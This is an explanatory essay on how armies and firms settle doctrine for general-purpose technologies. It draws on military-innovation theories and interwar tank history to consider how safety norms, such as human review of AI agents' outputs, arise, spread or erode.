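# How organizations settle on doctrine for new general-purpose technology, and what that means for AI agents

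## What is doctrine, and why is it hard to write for a technology with many uses?

Doctrine is an organization's shared, taught account of how it will use its people and tools to reach its aims. The term is mainly a military one, and officers study doctrine at school, rehearse it in exercises and rely on it in combat. After an army buys a new technology, its officers still have to develop doctrine for it by working out what it is for, who commands it and which precautions apply. This can take years. Firms face the same questions about new tools, although they rarely call the answers doctrine. Armies and firms now face these questions about AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by taking actions in software with limited human direction.

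The U.S. Army's *Doctrine Primer* (2019), a guide to the service's other manuals, defines Army doctrine as fundamental principles together with the tactics, techniques, procedures, terms and symbols that support them. It calls doctrine "authoritative" but says it "requires judgment in application". The Strategy Bridge's *The Nature of Military Doctrine* (2017) defines doctrine more loosely as the tangible form of a military's "institutional belief system", which is perhaps closer to how officers experience it.

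The political scientist Barry Posen, in *The Sources of Military Doctrine*, treats doctrine as one part of grand strategy, the collection of military, economic and political means and ends by which a state seeks security. A government's decision to defend an ally is strategy, and how its divisions would fight on the ally's territory is doctrine. Doctrine is easier to distinguish from equipment. A tank is equipment, while a teaching that tanks should move at the pace of the infantry is doctrine. Standing procedures are harder to separate from doctrine, because the U.S. Army counts them as part of it. A procedure is a fixed series of steps that soldiers perform the same way every time, such as sending the nine-line message that requests a medical evacuation. A soldier can know that message by heart without knowing where evacuation ranks among the battalion's priorities, which is the kind of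 thing the rest of doctrine covers.

Most U.S. Army doctrine is descriptive, meaning that commanders apply it with judgment and may depart from it. A smaller part is prescriptive, and soldiers must follow it. This part includes the laws of war and the control measures that keep units from firing on their own side. Since 2019, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior American officers, have described doctrine for operations across the services as "official advice" that is secondary to the commander's judgment.

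This matters for safety norms, which are written or customary limits on how people use a technology, meant to prevent accidents, unlawful harm or loss of human control. If the writers of a manual phrase such a limit as advice, a commander in a hurry can set it aside without breaking any rule. So a limit's presence in doctrine is fairly weak evidence that it binds anyone.

### Doctrine as a way to reduce uncertainty

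Militaries put a great deal of work into doctrine because, Posen argues, it reduces uncertainty. Fay (2016), in *Exploring the Politics of Military Doctrine*, lists the five sources of uncertainty that Posen identifies: domestic politics, intervention by the civilian officials who control the money, the mixed motives of the organization's members, the lack of chances to practise realistically, and the work itself, which is to destroy another organization that is trying to do the same to them.

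A known doctrine helps allies and adversaries see what a force is prepared to do, and helps civilian officials see what it needs. It also gives commanders a common framework. The U.S. Army gives the example that if every soldier already knows the tasks involved in a zone reconnaissance, a commander can order one without listing them. Doctrine also has to appeal to the people who will carry it out. When General William DePuy rewrote American doctrine for armored war in Europe in the late 1970s, many officers resisted, partly because its emphasis on the techniques of destroying enemy vehicles felt alien to their understanding of war.

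This account contains a tension that gets worse when the technology is new. An organization that values doctrine for the certainty it brings has a reason to settle on one early and keep it, but in unsettled times it would do better to keep several options open. Fay illustrates this by comparing Posen with Antulio Echevarria of the U.S. Army War College, who held that the years after the Cold War called for a variety of doctrines. The American military instead kept the doctrine it had and added information technology to its existing hardware.

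The record of the U.S. Army's main operations manual shows how uneven the pace of revision can be. The Army issued 22 editions between 1905 and 2019, on average about five years apart. The longest gap ran from 1923 to 1939, which is most of the period in which armies were working out what to do with tanks and aircraft. (A gap between editions doesn't prove that nobody was thinking, but it does mean that nobody was changing the book.)

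### General-purpose technologies

Doctrine is much harder to write for some technologies than for others. The economists Bresnahan and Trajtenberg gave the standard account of general-purpose technologies in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (1992; published in the *Journal of Econometrics* in 1995). Electricity is the usual example. Such a technology spreads to most sectors of the economy, keeps improving, and leads to further inventions by the people who use it. Much of the benefit therefore depends on what users invent and reorganize around it.

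*Engines of power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2023) contrasts general-purpose technologies with the submarine, which changed how navies fought but had a narrow range of uses and limited room for continued innovation. A navy that acquired submarines around 1900 could argue about whether they should guard harbours or hunt ships, but it did not have to ask whether they belonged to the navy or whether they would also change how the army paid its suppliers.

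With a general-purpose technology, those questions are open. Even one function of the computer, processing large amounts of data, is useful in targeting, logistics and codebreaking, and no single branch owns all three. Ding and Dafoe conclude that people can foresee very little of such a technology's effect on warfare, because the effect depends on long chains of further inventions. Narrower technologies differ only in degree. Ding and Dafoe grant that nuclear fission, with essentially one military application, still interacted with strategy in ways that nobody could predict. They also deny that aircraft qualify as a general-purpose technology, because aircraft propulsion has a limited range of applications, which is a reason for caution in drawing lessons for AI from the history of air power.

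Each of the three features makes doctrine hard to write in a different way. Because the technology has many uses, no office is the obvious one to write the doctrine, and several may write incompatible versions. Because the technology keeps improving, test results go out of date. The dependence on reorganization is probably the most awkward of the three, since an early trial that puts the new tool into an old organizational structure can make it look useless or safe for reasons that will not hold later.

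### AI agents

An AI agent is an AI model with tools and a goal, which takes a series of actions with limited human direction. An ordinary computer program follows steps fixed beforehand, but an agent's language model determines the actions, their order and their number during the task, as *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) describes. An agent also acts directly, whereas a chatbot produces text on which a person may then act. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested for these differences in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 widely used products. To qualify, a product had to be able to make at least three tool calls in a row without step-by-step instructions, and to change things on a computer as well as read them.

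*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* gives the example of a financial analyst's agent that queries a company database, fetches external market data, runs a calculation and emails the result.

A military staff could use an agent in much the same way. Suppose a brigade's logistics officers have an agent check overnight whether the units can carry out the next day's plan. It collects the fuel and ammunition reports, compares them with the plan, finds one battalion short, drafts a resupply request and places it in the depot's queue. Somebody has to decide whether an officer must read that request before it leaves the headquarters, and a rule requiring this is a safety norm.

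By late 2026 the strongest models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to new measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). They do worse where success is a matter of judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, 2026, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*). Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that estimates based on benchmarks like METR's overstate performance in real work, and puts them at 33 times the task length that OpenAI records internally and 41 times Google's.

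Agents are improving fast enough to cause problems for doctrine, whichever of these figures is right. Faisal reports that the length of tasks agents can complete doubles every 3.6 months, or about tenfold in a year. The U.S. Army estimates that its forces often need one to three years to fully understand a major change in doctrine, and that the change can take up to five years to reach everyone. Even if growth in real work is far slower than on the benchmarks, as Naam argues, a rule based on what agents cannot yet do reliably may be obsolete before the last unit has learned it. Retesting is the obvious remedy, but it may not be easy. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of their METR report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

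Even the vocabulary for AI agents is unsettled. The U.S. Army treats shared terms as a basic element of doctrine and requires soldiers to use them exactly as written. Staufer and colleagues call the existing definitions of agents nebulous and decline to choose among them. In the OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, an expert group reserves "agentic AI" for systems of several coordinated agents, a distinction many other writers ignore.

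### The formative period

The formative period is the years between an organization's first use of a technology and when its doctrine is settled. Dividing this period into four steps is useful, although real organizations overlap the steps and sometimes return to earlier ones. The example for all four steps is the norm that a person must read whatever an agent has written before it is sent.

Doctrine begins with scattered trials, as individual units or departments try the technology on whatever problem they have. In the middle of 2025, 62% of respondents to a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies said their organizations were at least experimenting with agents, a figure that Staufer and colleagues cite with a warning about hype. Rules at this step are local, so a cautious manager may insist on reading every email while another does not. The U.S. Army names local procedures and lessons learned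 as a first source of doctrine, so the cautious manager's habit could spread. It could equally disappear when that manager changes jobs, if nobody has written it down.

Rival concepts then emerge. In the Army's usage, a concept is a proposal for doing something significantly differently, usually 5 to 15 years ahead, and officers are supposed to test it before anyone treats it as doctrine. One group might propose that agents draft and people sign. Another might propose that agents act and people look only at exceptions. The first proposal includes the reading rule and the second doesn't, so if the second wins, the rule disappears without anyone having argued against it. The outcome depends heavily on what the trials measure. If evaluators count only hours saved, a reading rule will look like a waste of time, because the results won't show the errors it prevents. Scholars dispute who wins these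 contests and whether rivals outside the organization or careers inside it decide the outcome.

The organization then codifies the winning concept by writing it into manuals and funding it. A norm can gain the most at this stage. The U.S. Army's first general field manual, issued in 1905, reprinted in full General Orders 100, the Civil War instructions on the treatment of civilians and prisoners. The next three editions included extracts from the international conventions. Limits some forty years old thus became part of the book that every officer was supposed to know, and the Army still lists adherence to the law of war among the foundations of its doctrine. The budget matters as much as the text, because a rule that officers must read every message is worth little if the budget cuts the officers who would read them. An organization can also skip the writing, which leaves no text in which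 to include a limit. In the 1990s case that Echevarria describes, the American military bought information technology without developing suitable doctrine for it.

In the last step, the norm becomes routine. Instructors teach the new way, recruits know no other, and the change becomes hard to reverse. A norm that gets this far may survive out of habit, without anyone having to defend it. But it can also weaken while its wording stays the same. An officer who has approved four hundred correct requests will probably not read the next one very closely, so the approval no longer works as a precaution. Inspectors who check only whether someone pressed the approval button will miss this.

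### What counts as doctrine in a firm

Most firms spread their doctrine over several kinds of documents and settings instead of collecting it in a manual like an army's, and most of these apply to the financial analyst's agent. Permission settings determine what it can reach. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this the agent's action space, meaning its tools, its permissions and the systems it can communicate with. Approval rules determine where it must stop and wait for a person. Staufer and colleagues use a scale of autonomy based on the user's role, which runs from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. A firm that places its agents on such a scale has made a doctrinal choice, even if it doesn't think of it that way. Job descriptions establish which employee is responsible for the numbers in the email. Contracts divide liability among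 the firm, its clients and the software vendor, and industry standards add rules that the firm did not write.

Permission settings alone give a firm limited control over an agent. A firm may let an agent read client records and send email, each harmless by itself, but still want to forbid it from sending email after it has read the records. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* stresses that the steps interact, because what an agent retrieves early shapes what it writes later, and that a single task can take thousands of steps. An army has the same problem when it authorizes actions one at a time but has no position on the operation they add up to.

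The comparison between armies and firms has limits. Armies rarely test their doctrine against a real opponent, while a firm that lets agents answer customers hears from those customers the same day. The firm can probably correct a bad rule sooner, at least where the harm is visible and falls on someone who complains. The U.S. Army also says its doctrine changes slowly because soldiers' lives are at risk, and contrasts itself with venture capitalists, who can afford many failed bets in the hope of one large payoff. Most firms can tolerate more failure than an army but less than a venture capitalist.

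Armies and firms also differ in who writes their doctrine. An army writes its own, and a named official approves it, whereas a firm gets many of its rules from suppliers. Nearly all the products Staufer and colleagues examined run on three families of models, so decisions at a few AI companies shape what thousands of other firms' agents will and will not do.

Finally, a manual affects what people do only after they have learned it, whereas software enforces a permission setting as soon as someone turns it on. An agent without access to the payment system cannot make a payment, however persuasive the request. But an administrator can reverse that setting in seconds, without persuading the rest of the organization or even telling the colleagues who relied on it.

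## Who or what makes an organization change its doctrine?

The U.S. Army changed its doctrine five times between the end of the Second World War and September 2001, even though large organizations tend to resist change and armies are reputed to resist it most. Only one of the five changes came in wartime. Gallo (2018), in *Understanding Military Doctrinal Change During Peacetime*, a dissertation on the Army and the Marine Corps, counts three of them as fundamental. The other two, on counterinsurgency in the 1960s and "full-spectrum" operations in the 1990s, changed principle more than practice.

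Political scientists use the term "military innovation" for a major change in how a force fights, as distinct from the purchase of new equipment. Gallo borrows an example from James Q. Wilson, a scholar of bureaucracy, who noted that armies did not resist replacing horse-drawn carts with trucks. The trucks suited tasks that soldiers already had.

Explanations of military innovation fall roughly into two families. Bureaucratic accounts look at the interests, careers, routines and culture inside an organization. Competitive accounts look at pressure from rivals, whether enemy states, other services or other firms. The choice between them affects what one should expect of safety norms. If careers and routines decide, a precaution can survive a fierce arms race as long as somebody inside has a reason to defend it. If rivals decide, a precaution that slows a force down is in trouble no matter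 who likes it. (The theorists wrote about how forces fight, and safety norms were not their subject, so the steps from their theories to such norms are inferences.)

### Promotion

The best-known bureaucratic account is Stephen Rosen's *Winning the Next War* (1991). Rosen treats a military service as a political community in which power means control over who gets promoted. In his view, peacetime innovation begins when respected senior officers conclude from changes in the international security environment that the next war will be different. They develop a "theory of victory", an account of what that war will look like and how to win it. Other senior officers defend the existing theory, often because their own branches depend on it. The reformers win by creating a new path of promotion, so that young officers who practise the new way of fighting can reach the top without giving it up.

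Changing doctrine this way takes about as long as a career. The U.S. Navy's move from the battle fleet to the carrier task force and the Marines' move from small wars to amphibious assault each took more than two decades. In a newer example of the mechanism, which Haelig describes in *Contemporary American Military Innovation*, the U.S. Air Force created two career fields for drone operations and offered incentives to pilots who switched from manned aircraft.

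Rosen argues that civilians play a small part in changing doctrine. They can help by backing a strategy that senior officers already favour, but a politician's support does not make a dissenting officer legitimate to other officers.

Gallo offers two possible counterexamples to Rosen's theory, in which the Army changed how it fights without creating new careers. In the 1950s it reorganized its divisions for an atomic battlefield, adopting what it called the pentomic structure. In 1976 it adopted Active Defense, General DePuy's doctrine for armored war in Europe. Neither change created a new combat arm. But the Army gave up the pentomic division in the early 1960s and replaced Active Defense in 1982, so Rosen may still be right about which changes last, even if he is wrong about which ones happen. Gallo also objects that Rosen explains how innovation proceeds much better than why it starts,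 since in his account officers begin thinking about it because of a change outside the service.

On Rosen's account, people defend a safety norm if their careers depend on it. For example, a brigade might require an officer to read every resupply request that its AI agent drafts. That rule will have defenders at headquarters if checking the agent's work is a recognized specialty with its own route to senior rank. It probably won't if checking is an extra duty for a captain who moves on in a year.

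### Culture

Elizabeth Kier argues in *Imagining War* (1997) that civilians influence doctrine, but that neither they nor officers simply respond to foreign threats. In her theory, civilians first constrain the military in a way that reflects their beliefs about its proper place in society. Officers then interpret that constraint through their shared assumptions and values. Those assumptions rule out some doctrines before anyone has seriously compared them.

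Her main case is France between the wars. Politicians passed a law that shortened conscripts' service. French officers believed that short-term conscripts could not handle sophisticated technology or new offensive methods, so the army planned a defensive war. Officers with different assumptions might have drawn another conclusion from the same law.

The historian Douglas Porch replied that the officers may have been right about their conscripts. This is a serious problem for Kier, because a cultural explanation requires that the officers had a real choice. Her theory would also be hard to defend if services regularly adopted doctrines at odds with their own cultures. Gallo reports that after 1945 the Army and the Marines each feared that nuclear weapons had made it irrelevant, and each adopted a doctrine for the atomic battlefield that fitted badly with its traditions.

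Gallo proposes treating culture as a filter between an outside shock and the organization's response. This claim is weaker than Kier's but easier to defend, since something that resists change is unlikely to cause it. Culture can still have a large effect as a filter, because officers who regard a precaution as part of their profession may never consider a doctrine that omits it.

### Rival states

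Kenneth Waltz gives the purest version of the competitive account in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the founding text of neorealism. No higher authority protects states, so a state that falls behind its rivals risks defeat. Governments therefore imitate the armed forces that succeed, and over time the forces of competing states become more alike.

João Resende-Santos developed this into a fuller theory of emulation in *Neorealism, States, and the Modern Mass Army* (2007), which studies how Argentina, Brazil and Chile remodelled their armies on European lines. He argues that states copy the militaries that have succeeded in war, and that the level of outside threat determines how quickly and thoroughly they do so.

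The rise of Prussia fits this fairly well. The political scientist Michael Horowitz points out in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) that every country in Europe had access to railroads, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time in the mid-nineteenth century. The Prussians were the first to work out how to combine them to project power rapidly, and other armies reorganized after seeing the result. But a theory of copying cannot explain why the Prussians were first.

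Emulation theory would be weakened by evidence that a threatened state could copy a successful rival but didn't, or that an army copied another without any military reason. Theo Farrell found something like the second case in the Irish Army after independence. Horowitz cites Farrell's work as evidence that militaries often mimic the form of stronger ones even against their own interest. He adds that later research has found that military technology spreads in far more complicated ways than Waltz first suggested.

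Gallo points out that the U.S. Army changed its doctrine three times between 1945 and 1982, while the basic distribution of power between the United States and the Soviet Union stayed the same. He thinks threat explains these changes better than power does. A threat depends on an adversary's total strength, but also on its proximity, offensive capability and apparent intentions, which can change while the overall balance of power does not. In her study of the Soviet military, Kimberly Marten Zisk similarly found that officers revised their thinking about future war in reaction to changes in NATO's strategy.

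How emulation would affect safety norms depends partly on what outsiders can see. Suppose one army plans operations faster because it uses AI agents. Its rivals will probably notice the speed, but they may never learn which checks its officers carry out, so they could copy its use of agents without the precautions. If the checks were a well-known part of the army's method, they might spread along with it.

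### Rival services

A service also competes with its country's other services for money and standing. Harvey Sapolsky, who studied the Navy's missile program, argued that change harms a service but that losing a mission to a rival can do more harm. So services innovate when a new mission appears that no service controls yet, or when an old one reopens to competition.

Coté (1996), in *The politics of innovative military doctrine*, tested this idea on two missiles that the U.S. Navy developed for its submarines, Polaris and Trident II. The two cases make a good comparison because in both, national leaders worried that a Soviet attack could destroy the Air Force's land-based nuclear forces, and the Navy had a superior alternative. Only Polaris changed American nuclear doctrine. The Navy developed it as an alternative to the land-based forces while competing intensely with the Air Force, and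 those forces then became more survivable. By the time of Trident II, the two services were cooperating. The Navy presented the new missile as a complement to the land-based forces, and their survivability did not improve.

Coté concludes that relations between the services explain the difference better than civil-military relations or bargaining inside the Navy. He calls the causal link strong for Polaris and somewhat weaker for Trident II. He also argues that civilian leaders can manipulate service rivalry to produce innovation. In Gallo's summary, they can do this because services of roughly equal standing tend to ask civilians to settle their disputes. A reformer inside a service can also use the rivalry, by presenting a proposal as a loss for another service.

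This theory does not easily explain major changes that came out of cooperation. For example, the Army and the Air Force worked together on Active Defense and its successor, AirLand Battle, carefully dividing responsibilities between land and air. So rivalry can cause innovation but isn't necessary for it.

Rivalry also doesn't guarantee that the innovation is any good. The Army adopted the pentomic division while it was losing prestige and influence to the Air Force. Gallo judges that the division could not have kept the Army viable under hundreds of nuclear detonations, though it did give the Army an answer to people who thought ground forces were obsolete. Polaris is a more encouraging case for safety norms. Strategists generally regard survivable nuclear forces as safer, because a government that expects to keep them has less reason to fire early. Competition therefore improved survivability,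 which is close to a precaution, at a time when civilian leaders were worried that nuclear forces were vulnerable. Services competing over which can act fastest have no such reason to add precautions.

### Civilian intervention

Posen's theory draws on both families. It gives a bureaucratic explanation of behavior inside a service, where officers mostly keep the doctrine they have because innovation brings back the uncertainty that doctrine reduces. The pressure to change comes from competition between states. When a stronger enemy, a major new technology or a growing prospect of defeat alarms the government, civilians begin to interfere in military plans they had left alone. They lack the expertise to write a doctrine themselves, so they ally with a dissenting officer, whom Posen calls a maverick. When the threat is low, officers write doctrine to suit themselves.

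Posen's cases also come from the years between the world wars. He credits civilian intervention with Britain's air defense system and Germany's armored warfare, and attributes France's defensive doctrine to a lack of civilian intervention.

The theory predicts that major changes will not happen in peacetime without civilian pressure, but Gallo finds that they do. He examined seven doctrines in the two American services and concluded that civilian intervention did little to cause most of them. Civilians were most prominent in AirLand Battle and the Marines' maneuver warfare doctrine, but in both cases the services had turned to civilian reformers for ideas that already suited them.

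Civilian intervention is not sufficient either. President Kennedy pressed the Army to prepare for counterinsurgency, but the Army gave the task to its Special Forces and treated it as peripheral. Deborah Avant, who compared the American army in Vietnam with the British army in the Boer War, attributes the failure to divided authority in Washington, where the president commanded the Army but Congress controlled its budget. She too concludes that civilian intervention is neither necessary nor sufficient for innovation.

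Gallo's explanation is that services expect civilian intervention and act first to keep control of the change. In the 1990s, for example, the Army advertised its doctrine as covering every kind of conflict but made only limited, superficial changes for irregular war. This explanation somewhat complicates Gallo's case against Posen, because if officers revise doctrine to keep civilians out, civilians are influencing it without intervening. Gallo's evidence is strong against the claim that doctrine changes only when civilians step in, but weaker against the claim that officers must at least fear they might. Posen wrote in 2016 that militaries use doctrine to manage the risk of direct civilian intervention.

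The same behaviour is likely with safety norms. A service that expects lawmakers to regulate its AI agents has a reason to publish its own rule first, as does a firm that expects a regulator to step in. The rule may be sincere, but Gallo warns that an organization can easily abandon or reverse peripheral changes, especially those prompted by civilians, so the rule may not last once civilians stop paying attention. More hopefully, Michael Meese argues that civilian leaders are better at stopping a military innovation than at starting one. If he is right, a legislature that wants to forbid a particular use of AI agents has an easier job than one that wants the army to invent a good use.

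### The cost of adoption

An organization may fail to change its doctrine even when its officers are willing and its government is frightened. The Soviet Union tried for decades to adopt carrier warfare and failed. Horowitz developed adoption-capacity theory in a dissertation and a 2010 book to explain which organizations can adopt an innovation once it exists. In *The diffusion of military power*, he argues that two variables determine the outcome.

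Financial intensity is the money required to adopt an innovation. It is high when each unit of hardware is expensive, and higher still when the technology has no commercial uses. Organizational capital is the capacity for change that adoption requires. An adopter needs a lot of it if it must overhaul recruitment, training and doctrine, or if the change threatens the group that runs the organization, such as fighter pilots in an air force. A state that lacks the money or the flexibility can look for an ally, move towards neutrality or find a way to counter the innovation.

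When both demands are high, few states adopt. Aircraft carriers are the standard example. Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power* quotes Horowitz as saying that most countries have preferred to counter carriers with submarines and anti-ship missiles.

Nuclear weapons cost enormous sums but require relatively little reorganization. Innovations like this favour states that are already rich and powerful, although the advantage shrinks as knowledge spreads and costs fall.

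Suicide bombing, by contrast, costs little money but is very disruptive to the organization. The group loses trained members and needs recruits who will kill themselves for its aims, and groups with many levels of decision-making find it hard to change tactics. Horowitz uses these difficulties to explain why the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, which were older and had succeeded by other means, never adopted suicide bombing, while al-Qaeda did. More generally, he expects innovations that require major organizational change to handicap the wealthiest states and help smaller, nimbler ones.

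If an innovation is low on both, the theory implies that it should spread quickly and give the first adopter little lasting advantage.

Adoption-capacity theory would fail if old organizations with narrow missions took up disruptive innovations as readily as young ones. Testing this requires a measure of flexibility that does not depend on the outcome, because the theory explains very little if analysts can recognize a flexible organization only after it has adopted something. Horowitz measures a terrorist group's flexibility by its age. In an exchange on H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for scholars of international relations, Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued that using age is inconsistent with the management research behind the theory and that size would be a better proxy.

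Horowitz's 2018 article applies the theory to AI, where the organizational demands depend on how the technology is used. Project Maven, a Pentagon program to analyse drone footage, was relatively easy to adopt because it did not disturb any high-status military job. The X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on a carrier autonomously, threatened such jobs, and Horowitz cites the military's failure to fund it as an example of bureaucratic resistance. Software can spread cheaply once it is written, although the hardware and computing needed to create it may be expensive.

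He also comes closer than the other theorists to discussing safety. He writes that militaries will need trained people to assure the quality and reliability of AI applications, which in his theory's terms raises the organizational cost of adoption. A brigade could probably acquire a logistics agent much more easily than it could find officers able to tell a bad resupply request from a good one. Units short of such officers will be tempted to adopt the agent without having its requests checked.

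### Change from below

In a 2006 article, *The Future of Military Innovation Studies*, Adam Grissom sorted the field's theories into four schools. One explains innovation by relations between civilians and officers (Posen), one by rivalry between services (Coté and Sapolsky), one by rivalry within a service (Rosen) and one by culture (Kier). He objected that all four concentrate on senior officers and civilian policymakers. Scholars knew far less about innovation that begins in field units.

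One of his examples is the German 88 mm gun, which engineers designed to shoot down aircraft. German crews in the Spanish Civil War used it against tanks. An official review of anti-tank weapons in 1937 dismissed the gun for this purpose, yet it became one of the best-known anti-tank weapons of the Second World War. None of the four schools offers much explanation of how a crew finds a new use for its gun while headquarters disagrees.

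Researchers have since done much to fill this gap, mostly by studying how units adapt in wartime. A later survey in Small Wars Journal lists seven schools, adding one for change from below, one for leadership and one for the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of controlling subordinates who know more about their own actions than their superiors do.

Change from below is likely to matter more for AI agents than it did for aircraft carriers, because a few people with access to an agent can try it on a new task in an afternoon. Precautions, such as the cautious manager's reading of every email, would then also start as local habits, and headquarters may not know which units take them.

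Grissom also noticed that scholars in practice study only changes that improved military effectiveness. This bias limits what we can learn about safety from any of the theories. If a force drops a useful precaution and suffers for it, researchers are unlikely to classify the episode as innovation.

### Combining the theories

Gallo found that no single cause stood out across his seven doctrines, and he recommends treating the theories as answers to different questions. Foreign threats do most to explain when a service reconsiders its doctrine, particularly if its own survival or its hold on a mission is at stake. Competition between services also shapes what officers then write, and in his cases it mattered more than culture. Seven doctrines from two American services are limited evidence, but the distinction between when doctrine changes and what it says is plausible. It suggests that a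 race between states does not by itself determine whether safety norms survive. The race may force an army to write new doctrine for AI agents quickly, but whether that doctrine requires an officer to read each request would still depend heavily on who writes it and what they stand to gain or lose.

The table lists what each theory implies. The last column is all inference, though Horowitz's remarks on quality assurance give his row some direct support.

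| Theory | Driver of change | Prediction for a new technology | Prediction for safety norms (inference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion (Rosen) | Senior officers who open a new career path | Slow change, over roughly a generation of officers | A norm lasts if careers depend on upholding it |
| Culture (Kier) | Shared assumptions, applied to limits set by civilians | Officers consider only the uses that fit those assumptions | Norms that officers see as part of their profession survive best |
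| Emulation (Waltz, Resende-Santos) | Threat from rival states | Threatened states copy whoever has succeeded | Norms spread only if they are a visible part of the successful model |
| Service rivalry (Coté) | Competition for missions and money | Change comes where services contest a mission | Norms improve if civilians reward them and suffer if they reward speed |
| Civilian intervention (Posen) | A threat that leads civilians to step in | Little change until the threat rises | Civilians can impose norms, which may weaken once their attention moves on |
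| Adoption capacity (Horowitz) | Money and organizational flexibility | Cheap uses that disturb nobody spread first | Organizations skip norms that need scarce staff or new training |
| Change from below (Grissom) | Experiments by field units | Uses spread before there is any doctrine for them | Precautions vary by unit and disappear unless somebody records them |

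## Why did armies with similar tanks adopt different doctrines?

Between 1918 and 1940, the armies of Germany, Britain, France, the United States and the Soviet Union had access to similar engines, guns and armor plate, yet they wrote five different doctrines for the tank. German officers put tanks into divisions alongside infantry, artillery and engineers. British officers built brigades that consisted almost entirely of tanks. The French mostly tied their tanks to the infantry, and so did the Americans, because Congress required it. Soviet theorists wrote perhaps the most ambitious doctrine of the five, but their government then broke up the units built for it.

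Posen and Kier both drew on these armies for their theories, so the cases are a natural test of those theories. One army also adopted a new doctrine that probably made it worse, and Grissom found that scholars neglect such cases.

### Tank numbers in May 1940

When the Germans attacked in the west on 10 May 1940, they had neither more tanks than their opponents nor, on the whole, better ones. The blog post *WWII Myths* (2013), which takes its figures from published histories, counts 2,582 tanks in the ten German panzer (armored) divisions and 4,204 on the Allied side. France had 3,254 of the Allied tanks on its north-eastern front. The Allied total includes 330 British tanks still on their way from Britain, but the Allies had a wide lead without them. (Other counts differ by a few hundred, depending on which vehicles the historian includes.)

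About 57% of the German tanks were Panzer Is, which carried only machine guns, or Panzer IIs, which had a 20 mm gun. Many of the French tanks had guns of 37 mm or more. In *Germany's new form of war*, the historian Adam Tooze calls technological explanations of the victory a myth that was already circulating in the summer of 1940.

The tanks were not identical, though. O'Donnell (2025), in *Interwar Mechanization to Transformative Robotization*, points out that the Germans pioneered three-man turrets and radios. A French commander in a one-man turret had to find the target, load and fire, and often had no radio. These differences mattered, but they are hard to separate from doctrine, because an army that expects tanks to advance at the infantry's pace has little reason to pay for a radio in each one.

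### Germany

The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and forbade it to own tanks, so its early work was mostly on paper. General Hans von Seeckt, who led the army in the early 1920s, set up 57 committees to study the First World War. According to *Two Lectures* (Murray, 2002), they had to report which situations nobody had foreseen, how well prewar ideas had held up, what the new weapons implied and which problems remained unsolved. Units ran trials with dummy tanks, and some officers trained secretly with real ones at Kazan in the Soviet Union.

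German officers disagreed over how a small army could fight at all. In *The Promise and Surprising Peril of Military Innovation*, the political scientist Kendrick Kuo (2021) describes two radical proposals that the army considered and dropped. Seeckt wanted a small professional force to strike before the enemy had mobilized. The Ruhr crisis of 1923, when French and Belgian troops occupied Germany's main industrial region, convinced the army that this plan rested on exaggerated estimates. Other officers proposed a "people's war", in which guerrillas would delay an invader, but the guerrillas failed in exercises between 1927 and 1929.

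The German army settled on combined arms, meaning close cooperation between infantry, artillery, tanks and engineers. It had fought this way in 1918, and its manuals of 1921-23 and 1933 taught every branch to do so. The first three panzer divisions followed in 1935. In their doctrine, artillery supported every attack, while motorized infantry dealt with strongpoints that the tanks had bypassed and held captured ground. If enemy tanks appeared, the German crews were supposed to withdraw and lure them toward a hidden line of anti-tank guns.

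Kuo dates the German army's commitment to mechanized combined arms to 1932, the year before Hitler took power, which counts against Posen's view that German armored warfare came from civilian intervention. Murray likewise thinks that officers worked out the framework in the 1920s and that Nazi rearmament "fleshed out" it later. Hitler's support explains much less about how the ten panzer divisions fought than about how the army could afford them.

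### The blitzkrieg myth

Karl-Heinz Frieser, a German officer and historian, argues in *The Blitzkrieg Legend* (2013, a translation of a book first published in 1995) that Germany had no doctrine of lightning war, or blitzkrieg, in 1940. This contradicts the popular account, in which the Germans secretly perfected such a doctrine and then carried it out. German staff officers respected the French army and mostly expected another long war of attrition, so the victory surprised them. According to a 2006 review on HistoryNet, Frieser found that the Germans hardly ever used the word "blitzkrieg" and never in a precise doctrinal sense. People applied it to the victory afterwards.

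Frieser describes the campaign plan as a gamble by an army without a strategy for a long war against Britain and France. In *Maneuver and Breakthrough in 1940 France*, Jennings (2024) adds that the Germans adopted it hastily and that their crossings of the river Meuse near Sedan nearly failed. When General Heinz Guderian's superiors ordered him to stop and consolidate, he kept going and described his advance as a "reconnaissance in force". Erwin Rommel, who commanded a panzer division, turned off his radios so that nobody could recall him. The German high command tried to stop the maneuver while it was succeeding, so the maneuver was probably not settled doctrine.

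The Germans did have a settled way of giving orders, in which a commander explained the mission briefly and left the method to the officer on the spot. HistoryNet's reviewer, citing the book, reports that German units typically acted on orders within minutes, while the French rarely took less than two or three days, and that the Germans had at least twelve times as many trained radio operators.

Frieser may overstate the role of chance. One reviewer remarks that a fast, daring campaign that bewildered its victims "kind of sounds like blitzkrieg to me". Quarterly Review's *Victory in the West 1940 accident or design* objects that the radios were not there by chance, because Guderian had ordered them. The Germans seem to have had a doctrine for how a panzer division should fight, but not for how to win a war with panzer divisions. They took that second doctrine from their own publicity, and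 Frieser thinks it later kept them from seeing what had happened in 1940.

### France

French officers instead concluded from 1918 that firepower kills men who attack without preparation. Their 1921 manual taught what historians call the methodical battle. Artillery fired first, the infantry advanced a kilometre or two with tanks in support, and everyone then halted while the artillery prepared the next advance. Senior commanders controlled the timing. A 1936 revision of the manual kept the essentials.

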